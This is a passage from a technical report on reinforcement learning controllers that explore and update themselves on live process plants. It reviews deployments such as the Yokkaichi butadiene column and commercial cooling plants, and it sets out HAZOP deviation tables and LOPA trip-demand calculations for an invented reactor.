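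### How far the old remedies carry over to neural policies

Control theorists developed several remedies, and each would have helped in the warm-feed example. A dead zone makes the program ignore prediction errors below a threshold, on the assumption that they are noise. With a threshold of 0.3 °C, the 0.2 °C error would not have changed b. Parameter projection keeps each parameter within a range that engineers choose in advance. With a range of 0.02 to 0.06 for b, the estimate would have stopped at 0.02 and kept the right sign. An excitation monitor would have stopped both the updates and the forgetting while the valve was still, leaving P at 0.01.

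Dead zones, projection and similar remedies keep the parameters bounded under disturbances, but they do not guarantee exponential convergence to the true values without persistent excitation, according to *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022). In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps every signal bounded for a class of cases that includes the Rohrs example, however the setpoint changes. This answers Rohrs and colleagues, although the proof covers plants that the designer models with a single state variable. The bound may also allow temperatures above 105 °C.

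Stopping the updates is the easiest remedy to use with a neural policy, because the program only has to examine the data. Measuring excitation is harder, because a policy may have thousands of parameters and no ordinary plant record will be informative about all of them. Engineers would have to use a rougher test, such as whether the feed, temperature and valve have each moved by a minimum amount in the past hour.

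A dead zone is also easy to program, but its threshold is hard to choose. The critic's error δ mixes measurement noise, random plant behaviour and the critic's mistakes, so its size on a quiet day is a poor guide to which errors are safe to ignore.

Projection loses the most when the policy is a neural network. Engineers can set limits on b because they know roughly how much a cooling valve should cool a reactor, but they have no comparable knowledge about a single weight in a network. They could instead limit how far the policy's output may move from that of a reviewed version, for example to 3 points of valve opening over a fixed list of readings. This restricts behaviour directly, but only at the readings on the list. They could also penalise distance from the reviewed parameters, much as *MHE under parametric uncertainty* stops the drift in its example by pulling the estimate towards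 a fixed prior value.

The proofs extend only partly to deep networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that adaptive controllers with deep networks generally adjust only the outer layer, because convergence is very difficult to prove otherwise. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that a deeper or wider network may fit the plant better but reduce the modelling error that the loop can tolerate. It leaves the size of this effect to future research. An owner who wants the strongest theoretical support should therefore prefer a design that updates only the outer layer.

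### Forgetting the rare cases

A policy can lose good behaviour when new data overwrite it, as well as through drift along directions that the data do not reveal. A policy that trains for months on normal operation may lose its response to a cold start-up, because the same parameters determine its behaviour in both conditions. Machine learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Many programs keep a memory of old transitions and train on random samples from it. A memory of 100,000 transitions, logged once a minute, covers 69 days, so an annual start-up drops out long before the next one. Even while it is in the memory, a two-hour start-up accounts for only 120 of the 100,000 transitions, and about three in four training batches of 256 contain none of them.

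Recent studies suggest that some forgetting is normal. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) found it in all of a range of deep learning tasks, including tasks whose data did not change over time. One test used a deep Q-network, a neural version of Q-learning, to balance a pole on a moving cart. Across the study, a moderate amount of forgetting made learning more efficient, so eliminating it may also remove some of the benefit of learning online.

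It is also hard to predict which skills a controller will lose. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning programs to find short routes through one graph, then trained them on another and retested them on the first. Forgetting varied widely over a hundred trials, and the similarity of the two tasks had no statistically significant effect of its own. This master's thesis used small puzzles and programs that learned with tables instead of neural networks, so it gives no forgetting rate for a reactor. It is still a reason not to assume that a policy will keep its winter behaviour through the summer just because operation in the two seasons is similar.

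Process plants also differ from the settings of most earlier work in that their conditions can change gradually, as when a jacket fouls or the season changes. Gradual change makes it difficult to decide when an old skill needs protection. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that researchers had not yet tested the methods closest to its own in settings that evolve continually. Its method stores what it learns on several timescales, so that slower parts retain older knowledge while faster parts adapt.

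A controller can also keep its old abilities but become less and less able to acquire new ones. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) calls this loss of plasticity and distinguishes it from forgetting. Reported symptoms include shrinking gradients and growing parameters. On a plant, a controller might follow years of slow changes and then fail to adapt when the owner installs a new catalyst. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that evaluators must assess both problems together over time, because a method can protect old abilities by restricting new learning. Retesting start-up and other rare cases after each update would reveal forgetting, but engineers would need a separate test, probably in a simulator, to check whether the controller can still adapt.

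### Learning the wrong lesson

A policy can also learn something false from informative data. If a temperature sensor reads 2 °C low, any controller that holds the reading at 85 °C will hold the reactor at 87 °C. Replacing the sensor will fix this error, but a controller that learned from the faulty readings may still act on what it learned from them.

A stuck sensor is worse. Suppose the reading stays at 85 °C for six hours and the reward penalises the use of cooling water. In the log, closing the valve saves water and never raises the temperature, so each update moves the policy towards less cooling. The alarm can catch this only if it uses a different sensor, which is a check recommended in the first section's worksheet. Once someone finds the fault, the program should also discard the six hours of data and restore the parameters from before the fault began.

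Operators can distort what the program learns even when they act correctly. If the policy requests 40% but an operator has taken manual control and set the valve to 70%, a program that learns from the logged request will attribute the resulting cooling to a 40% opening. Recording the actual valve position fixes this error, but the data can still be misleading. If operators always step in at 93 °C, the data contain many hot reactors that recovered and none that ran away. Unless the program penalizes each intervention, the critic may assign 93 °C a low cost because operators rescued the reactor. Deleting the manual periods doesn't help, because it removes the most difficult moments from the record.

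Even with accurate data, the critic's estimates tend to be too optimistic. The policy moves towards whichever action has the lowest estimated cost, and the critic has often underestimated that action's cost. Suppose ten valve positions all have a true cost of 10, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 6.9. The critic then uses this low estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, which spreads the error. On a live plant, the program can correct the estimate only by running the reactor at the chosen position. Several widely used algorithms reduce the bias by training two critics and using the higher cost estimate.

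A reward that favors running close to a limit can cause trouble even when the controller's estimates are accurate. Suppose each extra degree adds 1 unit an hour to the reward through higher production, and crossing the 95 °C alarm subtracts 100. If the hottest reading in each hour varies around the target temperature with a Gaussian standard deviation of 1.5 °C, the target with the highest average reward is 91.2 °C, and the reactor crosses the alarm about once every eight days. After a calm fortnight in which the standard deviation falls to 1 °C, further learning moves the target to 92.3 °C. When normal variation returns, the reactor crosses the alarm about once every 28 hours until the policy adapts again. A larger penalty would widen the margin, but the learning program would still set it. Engineers who want a fixed margin have to set it outside the reward, where updates cannot change it.

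## Have controllers learned on real plants while they ran?

Controllers have learned on live equipment, but the best-documented cases are cooling systems and a laboratory water tank. The chemical and gas plant deployments that vendors publicise appear to use policies that engineers trained in a simulator before installing them. The table sorts the main cases by what happened on the equipment.

| Equipment | Did the controller explore on it? | Did learning change the controller during use? |
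|---|---|---|
| Butadiene column, Japan | None reported | None reported, though engineers installed a modified version |
| Fadhili gas plant, Saudi Arabia | None reported | None reported |
| Google server floor | Yes, three hours of random moves | Yes, the program kept updating its model |
| Two commercial cooling plants | Yes, on 5% of decisions | Yes, the program retrained daily |
| Laboratory water tank | Yes, through repeated setpoint steps | Yes, the program changed the PID settings |
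| Drinking-water treatment plant | No, the program only made predictions | No, the learning used a replay of stored data |

"None reported" is weaker than "no", because a press release can leave things out.

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, runs a distillation column at Yokkaichi that separates butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level must stay steady to protect product quality, and the column should use as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Conventional control had not achieved both. Until 2022, operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article produced with Yokogawa's support.

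Yokogawa, an automation company, began the project with the plant in August 2020. The team built a simulator of the column and used it to train a policy with FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* that it needs about 30 learning trials. The team used the simulator even though so few trials might make training on a live column conceivable.

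Before the policy controlled any valves, engineers compared its behaviour with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and then with live data. Yokogawa (2022) also lists a check on whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions. If the engineers could not easily explain a behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training the policy.

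For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer system that runs the plant's ordinary control loops. This let the team observe the policy's decisions on the real column at little risk. But because operators could reject recommendations, the period did not fully test how the column would behave if all of them took effect.

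That test began on 17 January 2022, when the policy took direct control of the valves, and ran for 35 days (840 hours), until 21 February. Control Global reports no manual takeover and no off-specification product in that time. Rule-based limits constrained the policy's moves. The existing alarms stayed active, as did the interlocks (logic that blocks an action unless set conditions hold). Operators could also stop the policy and return to ordinary DCS control.

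In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, a member of the ENEOS team recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The team also says the policy can work both valves at once, which a human operator cannot. A node-by-node hazard study captures such combined moves poorly, and this policy made them even though, as far as anyone has reported, it was not learning at the time.

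By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's users conference that there had been no model-related problems, according to Control Global. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system used 40% less steam than manual control. This figure is based on the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, according to a footnote, so it does not describe the whole plant's consumption.

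The fallback to ordinary control may be less reliable after so long, because it depends on operators adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, and people lose practice at tasks they no longer perform. None of the accounts mentions drills in which operators take back control of the column.

### Did anyone retrain the policy?

Yokogawa's accounts of whether the AI control model changed after a shutdown are hard to reconcile. Its 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. According to the customer story, however, a new version with higher stability began operating in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. Yokogawa had modified the model using information about its behaviour and data analyses from ENEOS.

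Both accounts could be true if "same model" means the same basic design, or if the 2023 release refers to a later shutdown, but it is unclear whether either explanation is correct. It is also unclear whether Yokogawa retrained the policy in the simulator or changed it some other way. The customer story mentions another model under construction, and the ENEOS team planned to return to the current model if the new one failed.

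The four-year record therefore probably covers at least two versions of the policy. Engineers made the one change that the accounts describe between periods of operation. No account describes the policy changing itself while it controlled the column. The customer story calls the model "self-learning", but it describes that learning as taking place on the simulator.

### What "adapt" means at Fadhili

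Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco have installed several FKDPP controllers at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers control the unit that uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power.

The article mentions no learning from live data, though it also says the controllers can "adapt" to scenarios that their training did not explicitly include. Engineers built a detailed simulator, trained the controllers there, tested them against a range of disturbances and then introduced them to the unit one part at a time. The plant's safety and interlock functions stayed in place.

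A frozen policy can "adapt" in a looser sense, because it outputs a valve position for any readings, including ones that never came up in training. Yokogawa used the phrase "autonomous control AI" in this way in a 2022 release, for a controller that can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The distinction matters in a hazard study because engineers can at least test a frozen policy's response to an unfamiliar state in advance and expect the same response later, which they can't do if the policy is learning. An owner who is told that a controller adapts can find out which sense is meant by asking whether any stored parameter changes after installation.

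Among chemical plants, the Eastman test described earlier came closer to live learning, although engineers planned its perturbations.

### Three hours of random moves on a server floor

The evidence is mixed on whether Google's data-centre cooling shows that reinforcement learning can run physical plant, though it is often cited as proof. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) traces the well-known 40% reduction in cooling energy to neural-network recommendations in 2016, and notes later criticism that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not simply predictive control.

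In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) give a much fuller account of one experiment. They call their method reinforcement learning, although the controller used model predictive control with a learned linear model. The controller explored and updated its model on a live server floor.

The floor had dozens of air handling units, each with a fan and a cooling-water valve. The program began with a model that predicted no change at all. Every 30 seconds it moved each control by a random amount:

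uₜ₊₁ = max(u_min, min(u_max, uₜ + vₜ)), with vₜ ~ Uniform(−Δ, Δ).

Δ limits the size of each move, partly to protect the hardware from wear. The range from u_min to u_max, which the team based on historical data, limits the values a control can reach. Without the range limit, a control's drift from its starting point after three hours (360 steps) would have a standard deviation of about 11Δ.

The team then compared three models, using each to control the floor for about a day. The first was trained on the three hours of random moves. The second was trained on a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data. The third was trained on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action it currently rated best, within the safe range. When temperature and pressure were close to target, the average cost of fan power and water was 110 with the first model,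 118 with the second and 140 with the third. The order was the same at high and low server loads and at both ranges of water temperature. A day per model is short, but the result fits the argument that steady control makes it hard to learn how a plant responds.

After the random phase, the program kept updating its model while it controlled the live equipment. To keep data from steady operation from dominating the model, it applied a dead zone, using a reading only if the prediction error exceeded two standard deviations. Lazic and colleagues note that a long-running system might need further exploration to handle drift or rare conditions, but they did not consider that case.

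*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* credits this work with a 17.9% cost reduction. It also cites a later deployment by Zhan and colleagues (2025), which saved 14–21% of energy in a production data centre using offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from stored data.

### Daily learning in two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of exploration and online learning together. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a controller called BCOOLER on two chiller plants, which supply cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

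Every five minutes, BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows. It considered only combinations that met 59 constraints on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted energy use and 24 measured quantities that had to stay within limits. BCOOLER discarded a combination if, for any quantity with an upper limit,

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions > limit.

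Suppose a water temperature limit is 45 °F. A combination with a predicted peak of 44.5 °F passes if the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, but not if it is 0.8 °F.

BCOOLER usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 of the 288 it made each day, it explored instead. It gave uncertain combinations a bonus and drew one at random, favouring those with better scores. Exploratory choices had to pass the same filter as the others, but the filter relied on predictions from the same networks that scored energy use, so an error in those networks could affect both the filter and the scores.

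The program retrained its networks every day. At first their predictions tended not to depend on the settings at all, because Trane's fixed rules had rarely changed many of them. The team eventually discarded the data from Trane's rules and trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although there was only about a tenth as much of it. The engineers also wrote tests of basic physical relationships, such as the effect of running an extra chiller at low load. They came to decide whether to deploy a new model mainly by its combined score on these tests.

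Control returned to Trane's rules if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable combination. Staff at either company could also disable BCOOLER if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume.

Each test lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's rules controlling the plant on alternate days. BCOOLER used 9% less energy than Trane's rules on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It met the limits on measured quantities most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did. Some violations by both controllers happened because the teams had set the limits too tightly. Luo and colleagues mention that BCOOLER was sometimes "kicked out" over data problems, but they don't say how often.

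The savings grew during the test. Luo and colleagues offer online learning as one possible explanation, along with software fixes and cooler autumn weather. They had no time to run variants of the controller side by side, so the experiment does not show how much a copy that did not keep learning would have saved.

One of BCOOLER's successes also shows how a learned correction could go wrong. The sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F in the pipe. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting could put the pipe 2 °F over its limit until new data corrected the model. Luo and colleagues saw sudden jumps in readings after a recalibration. Slightly warm water is a nuisance in an office building, and the team accepted small violations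 of such limits, but a reactor with a 105 °C trip leaves less margin for such errors.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Most other work on building cooling stayed in simulation. The exceptions that Luo and colleagues list were small, covering one room, one office floor, and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

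### Learning on a tank, and predicting for a water plant

Process control has only a few physical experiments of its own. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, found real-world validation in only a handful of the studies they reviewed. Their own controller learned directly on a tank of water in a Honeywell laboratory, without first training in a simulator or on stored data.

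The policy was an ordinary PID controller that set the flow of water into the tank, and the program adjusted its four parameters. This gave the learning a reasonable starting point, since even a badly tuned PID controller roughly follows its setpoint. The program stepped the level between setpoints of 60, 63 and 65 cm and used the resulting data to update the parameters. If tracking became too poor, the software could switch to a set of parameters known to stabilise the tank, so that the next step would begin from steady conditions.

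Each step lasted about four minutes, and performance levelled off after about ten steps, or less than 40 minutes. The average tracking error was then 18% lower than with a standard tuning formula and 27% lower than with a commercial auto-tuner, which finishes in about 10 minutes. A control engineer can also read the four PID parameters that Lawrence and colleagues used and judge whether they are sensible, which a deep network would not allow. Someone could then hold those parameters constant and end the learning, much as an engineer ends a plant test.

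Dogru, Wieczorek and colleagues (2021) report another tank experiment in *Online reinforcement learning for a continuous space system with experimental validation*. They say that using reinforcement learning on such systems in real time is still difficult and largely unresolved.

In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict sensor readings at a full-scale drinking-water plant, such as the pressure on a filter membrane. The study was not a further deployment of a learning controller, because the networks did not control the plant and the researchers simulated the "deployment" by feeding stored plant data to the program in order, as if the readings were arriving live. In one test, the program trained on November's data and then predicted the first week of December.

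A program that kept learning during the replay predicted better than one that did not. River water varies with the weather and the seasons, and this result is evidence that a plant can change enough for online learning to help. The replay provides no evidence about safety, because its predictions could not affect a chemical dosing pump.

### How much the record can support

Most of the plant figures come from companies with an interest in the result. Yokogawa sells FKDPP, and ENEOS and Aramco are its customers. Google and Trane ran the building tests themselves. Companies are also less likely to report on a controller they switched off after a month, so the published cases probably look better than deployments as a whole. The accounts of the Yokkaichi column, the Fadhili plant and the two commercial buildings describe no accident caused by the controller. This is weak evidence of how often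 such accidents happen, since nobody has published a count of all the deployments.

Even a record without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without one show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T per hour. The 840 hours at Yokkaichi therefore rule out a rate above about one failure every 12 days. Four years of continuous running without a failure would rule out a rate above one every 16 months. To demonstrate 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, the lowest rate that HSE lets designers claim for an ordinary control system, the column would have to run for 34 years without a failure.

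These figures also assume that the policy stays the same. When a controller retrains daily, each version has a track record of at most one day. An owner could reasonably treat the tests as evidence about the learning procedure instead, because every version comes from the same program with the same limits. But two three-month tests with daily retraining contain only about 180 updates. If none of them did any harm, the chance of a harmful update is, by the same rule, below about 1 in 60, which still allows one every two months.

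## How would a hazard study record exploration and learning as deviations?

The operating record is too short to show how often an experiment or an update does harm, so a hazard study team has to work out beforehand what harm each could do. On the invented reactor's worksheet, the controller appears only as a cause of "less cooling-water flow". The team could instead examine the controller as a node. Primatech allows such nodes, including control loops and procedure steps.

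### Writing exploration into the design intent

If the design intent is only to "hold the reactor at 85 °C", every experiment is a deviation under the guide word "as well as", which Primatech defines as achieving all of the intention together with something else. That entry is correct but not very useful, because it covers both a harmless 2-point valve movement and a dangerous 20-point one.

A fuller statement of the intent could read: "Hold the reactor at 85 °C. When the reactor is steady and every protection layer is working, move the cooling valve by up to 2 points for up to 30 minutes to learn how the temperature responds. Change the policy only at agreed times, using checked data." The agreed experiment is now part of the intent, and only departures from the intent are deviations. The guide word "more" leads to a probe that is too large or too long, "after" to one that continues when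 it should have stopped, and "reverse" to a policy that responds the wrong way.

Primatech warns that teams often pick parameters from a checklist without considering the whole design intent, and so miss scenarios. The risk is greater with a controller that explores or learns, because an ordinary checklist includes flow, temperature and pressure but not "policy update".

Some researchers have given the guide words new meanings for machine learning. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, "less" can mean less data, and "part of" can mean an incomplete structure, definition or setting. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever adapts them.

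A checklist from STPA may work better for updates. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats a change to a model as a control action. Analysts then consider what would happen if the action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Its example is software in which data scientists modify language models, but the checklist also suits a reactor. If an update is absent, the controller may keep using a policy suited to a clean jacket after the jacket has fouled. If an update stops early, the plant may be left with parts of both the old and new policies.

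### Eight deviations for the invented reactor

The following table is an illustration and does not come from a real study. The guide word is in brackets.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Means of detection | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe larger than intended (more) | Engineer enters 20 points instead of 2 | Too little cooling; temperature passes 95 °C and may reach 105 °C | Log of requested and permitted moves; alarm at 95 °C | Fixed limit on probe size, held outside the learning program; trip at 105 °C |
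| Probe during start-up, a sensor fault or an interlock bypass (before) | Program checks only that the temperature reading is near 85 °C | Probe begins with a smaller margin, a false reading or a missing safeguard | Start-up signal; comparison of two sensors; register of bypasses | Logic that permits probing only when all three checks are clear |
| Probes on feed and cooling together (as well as) | Program schedules the two inputs separately | More heat and less cooling at once; two tolerable rises add up | Display of all active probes | One probe at a time, or a joint limit; trip |
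| Probe continues after an alarm (after) | Controller receives no alarm signal | Probe works against the operator's response | Comparison of alarm and probe logs | One-way signal from the alarm that ends the probe; trip |
| Update mid-batch or at shift handover (early) | Program installs each policy as soon as training ends | Behaviour changes while a batch is hot, or as operators who do not know of the change take over | Version number and time of change on the operators' screen | Permitted times for updates; limit on how fast the valve can move |
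| Update learned from bad data (other than) | Temperature sensor sticks at 85 °C for six hours | Policy learns to save water by closing the valve | Comparison with a second sensor; test of the new policy on fixed readings | Delay before data enter training; separate sensors for alarm and trip |
| Reversed response to warm feed (reverse) | Quiet data leave the estimated cooling effect with the wrong sign | Controller closes the cooling valve as the temperature rises | Test that a hotter reading never produces less cooling | Rejection of any update that fails the test; trip |
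| Failed return to the earlier policy (part of) | Program restores the old parameters but keeps the new input scaling | Cooling response is wrong, although operators believe they have cured the fault | Comparison of the restored policy's outputs with stored ones | One stored package for parameters and scaling; conventional controller as fallback |

The simple reactor model from the earlier sections roughly estimates the time available in the first row. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, a 2-point probe held for 30 minutes warms the reactor by 1.9 °C. A 20-point probe takes it past the alarm in 15 minutes and past the trip setting in 35, if nothing else moves the valve. This gives the operator about 20 minutes to act between the alarm and the trip. A real reactor would leave less time, because the model is linear and does not include the runaway.

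Suppose the team accepts a feed probe that warms the reactor by 5 °C and a cooling probe that also warms it by 5 °C. If the effects add, running both probes at once takes the reactor from 85 °C to its alarm at 95 °C.

The invented controller has no connection to the alarm. This is a sensible design because the controller cannot interfere with the alarm, but it also means the alarm cannot stop an experiment, so a probe continues after an alarm. A one-way signal from the alarm to the controller would let the alarm end the probe without giving the controller any access to the alarm.

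Restoring an earlier policy can fail because the network's parameters are only part of the controller. Many programs divide each reading by a measure of its recent spread before passing it to the network. Suppose the program divided temperature errors by 1 °C when the old policy was in use, but divides them by 2 °C after a month of rough operation. If engineers restore only the old parameters, a 4 °C rise reaches the network as 2 instead of 4, and the controller opens the cooling valve about half as far as it should.

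A conventional fallback avoids this dependence on an earlier network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a planned flight test in which safety trips switch off the experimental autopilot and restore the aircraft's normal flying qualities. On the reactor, a PID controller could serve as the fallback, but the team would also have to study the switchover. If the PID controller's accumulated error has grown while it was out of use, the valve will jump when the controller takes over.

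### Does "control loop fails, more flow" already cover this?

An experienced study leader might object that none of these rows is needed, because the standard entry "Control loop fails, more flow" and its counterpart for less flow largely cover the consequence of one bad move. Extra rows also add work, and *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* warns of a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations. Adding eight rows to every pipe and vessel would waste the team's time, which is a good reason to put them under a single node for the controller.

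A working controller doesn't always help, although the standard entry assumes it does. In *Use of LOPA Concept to Support Automated Simulation-Based HAZOP Study*, Danko, Janošovský and colleagues (2018) simulated a cooled reactor much like the invented one, with a setpoint of 86 °C and a safety limit of 97 °C. They tested four changes to one feed, first with constant cooling and then with a conventional controller adjusting it. After increases of 30% and 66%, the controller brought the reactor back to its setpoint. After a 120% increase and after a 17% decrease, its actions reinforced the disturbance and set off oscillations.

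Nothing had failed in either case. A team could easily have dismissed a 17% fall in feed as harmless, since less feed normally means less heat. The controller in this simulation had fixed settings, so the team would need to find the problem only once. If a controller learns online, the disturbances it handles badly may differ from one version to the next. Engineers could repeat the two-stage test in a simulator for each new version, but it would cover only the disturbances they think to include. Danko and colleagues leave simultaneous changes to future work.

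The standard entry also leaves out timing. A random controller failure is unlikely to coincide with the two hours a year when someone has bypassed an interlock, but a controller that probes every two hours will almost certainly run an experiment then unless something prevents it. The entry also omits coordination between feed and cooling, because the team studies them as separate nodes.

Common causes are the hardest to see from separate rows. One faulty temperature sensor could mislead the policy, satisfy the condition that permits probing, and corrupt the training data. An update can also affect several units together. For example, four identical reactors might share one policy. If each instead had its own ordinary controller that failed independently once in ten years, two would fail within a day of each other about once in 3,000 years. A single bad update to the shared policy could push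 all four towards their trips on the same hot afternoon, and all four would then need the same operators and cooling-water supply.

### How often will the trip have to act?

Frequency is easier to examine with numbers. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which often follows a HAZOP, the analyst estimates how often an initiating event occurs and multiplies this by the chance that each independent protection layer fails. The calculation here leaves out the alarm and the relief valve at first, for simplicity.

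Suppose an ordinary controller failure would take the reactor to 105 °C once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 100 demands. The expected frequency of accidents is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one in 1,000 years.

Now suppose that probes send the reactor to 105 °C four times a year. The same arithmetic gives

4 × 0.01 = 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years.

The HAZOP entry for "less cooling-water flow" is the same in both cases. Four excursions a year may not look like poor performance, because if the controller makes ten probes a day, only about one in 900 goes wrong. To match the ordinary controller's rate of one excursion in ten years, no more than one probe in 36,500 could go wrong.

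The starting figures are reasonable. The failure rate of 0.1 a year is just above HSE's floor for an ordinary control system, which comes to 0.09 dangerous failures a year. A trip that fails once in 100 demands is on the border between safety integrity levels 1 and 2 in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. However, four demands a year is above the low-demand limit of one a year, so the second calculation is outside the method's range.

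This limit exists because a trip's chance of failing depends on how long a fault can stay hidden. Suppose the shut-off valve seizes 0.02 times a year on average and technicians test it once a year. Each fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the trip is out of action 1% of the time. A rare demand therefore has a 1% chance of arriving while the valve is seized, which is the "once in 100" figure. With four demands a year, multiplying by that figure predicts 0.04 accidents a year. But if each fault can cause only one accident before someone repairs the valve, there can't be more than 0.02 accidents a year on average.

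A better estimate is

accidents per year = λ · [ 1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT) ],

where λ is the number of dangerous trip failures a year, D the number of demands a year and T the time between tests in years. The square bracket is the chance that a demand arrives after the valve seizes and before the next test.

| Demands a year | Simple multiplication | Estimate with hidden faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
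| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

As demands become more frequent, the accident rate approaches 0.02 a year, the rate at which the trip fails. This is why engineers judge a frequently used trip by its dangerous failures per hour. Here, 0.02 a year is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which falls in safety integrity level 1 under IEC 61511.

The simple answer of 0.04 could still be correct for a different fault. Some valves stick only when they have to move, even if they were tested recently, so each demand carries its own risk. A real trip can have both kinds of fault, so four excursions a year would make accidents roughly 15 to 40 times as frequent as the ordinary controller failure did.

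The alarm could bring the trip back within the low-demand range. If operators stop nine in ten excursions at 95 °C, the trip has 0.4 demands a year, and multiplication gives 0.004 accidents a year. But this credit depends on operators treating every alarm as real. If experiments had made them complacent and they stopped only half of the excursions, the trip would have two demands a year.

The team would still have to guess the number of excursions before the controller has run. Pasman and Rogers recommend monitoring a plant after its HAZOP, including near misses and upsets, to find scenarios that the team overlooked. The same monitoring could replace the guess with a count for a controller that explores. The count should include every probe that took the reactor further than planned, not only those that reached the trip, because waiting for trip demands would take years.

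### What the study team needs to see

To review a learning controller, a team needs to know more than that it optimises the reactor. The table below lists the minimum information, with invented values. Each item supports at least one row of the deviation table.

| Information | Example for the invented reactor |
|---|---|
| Action bounds | Cooling valve between 20% and 90% open; probes of at most 2 points; one input at a time |
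| Rate limits | Cooling valve closes by at most 1 point a minute but may open at any speed |
| Conditions that suspend exploration | Temperature outside 83–88 °C; any active alarm; start-up; manual control; two sensors more than 1 °C apart; any bypassed interlock |
| Update schedule | At most one update a day, between 10:00 and 14:00, and none during start-up |
| Version record | Parameters, input scaling, training data, test results and installation time of every version |

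The team should also find out where each bound takes effect. A bound inside the learning program can fail along with that program, for example if an engineer loads the wrong settings file.

Rate limits should apply to the valve's total movement, whatever the reason for it. If the old policy sets the valve at 50% and its replacement sets it at 35%, both positions are within bounds, but the swap would close the valve by 15 points at once. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, addressed a similar hazard in a program that recommends drug doses to doctors. It could recommend a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and they redesigned the model to reduce this hazard. On the reactor, the limit should be looser for opening than for closing, because a valve that could open by only 1 point a minute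 would be too slow in an emergency.

As well as limits on what the controller may do, the team needs evidence of what it does within them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out documents that would help, including a training plan, a development log that records the reward function, and a log of erroneous behaviour that covers sequences of states as well as single errors. A separate team writes the final verification plan, which the developers do not see while building the policy.

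Their worked example shows the value of this separation. A simulated vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trials, and a HAZOP had identified a substantial risk to its cargo after about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In ordinary trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time and spent an average of 15.5 steps in those zones. When the verification team started it close to an obstacle, the figures were 57.6% and 23.5 steps, so it met neither requirement. The equivalent test on the reactor would start at 93 °C with warm feed. An average over months of quiet operation would provide little evidence about that case.

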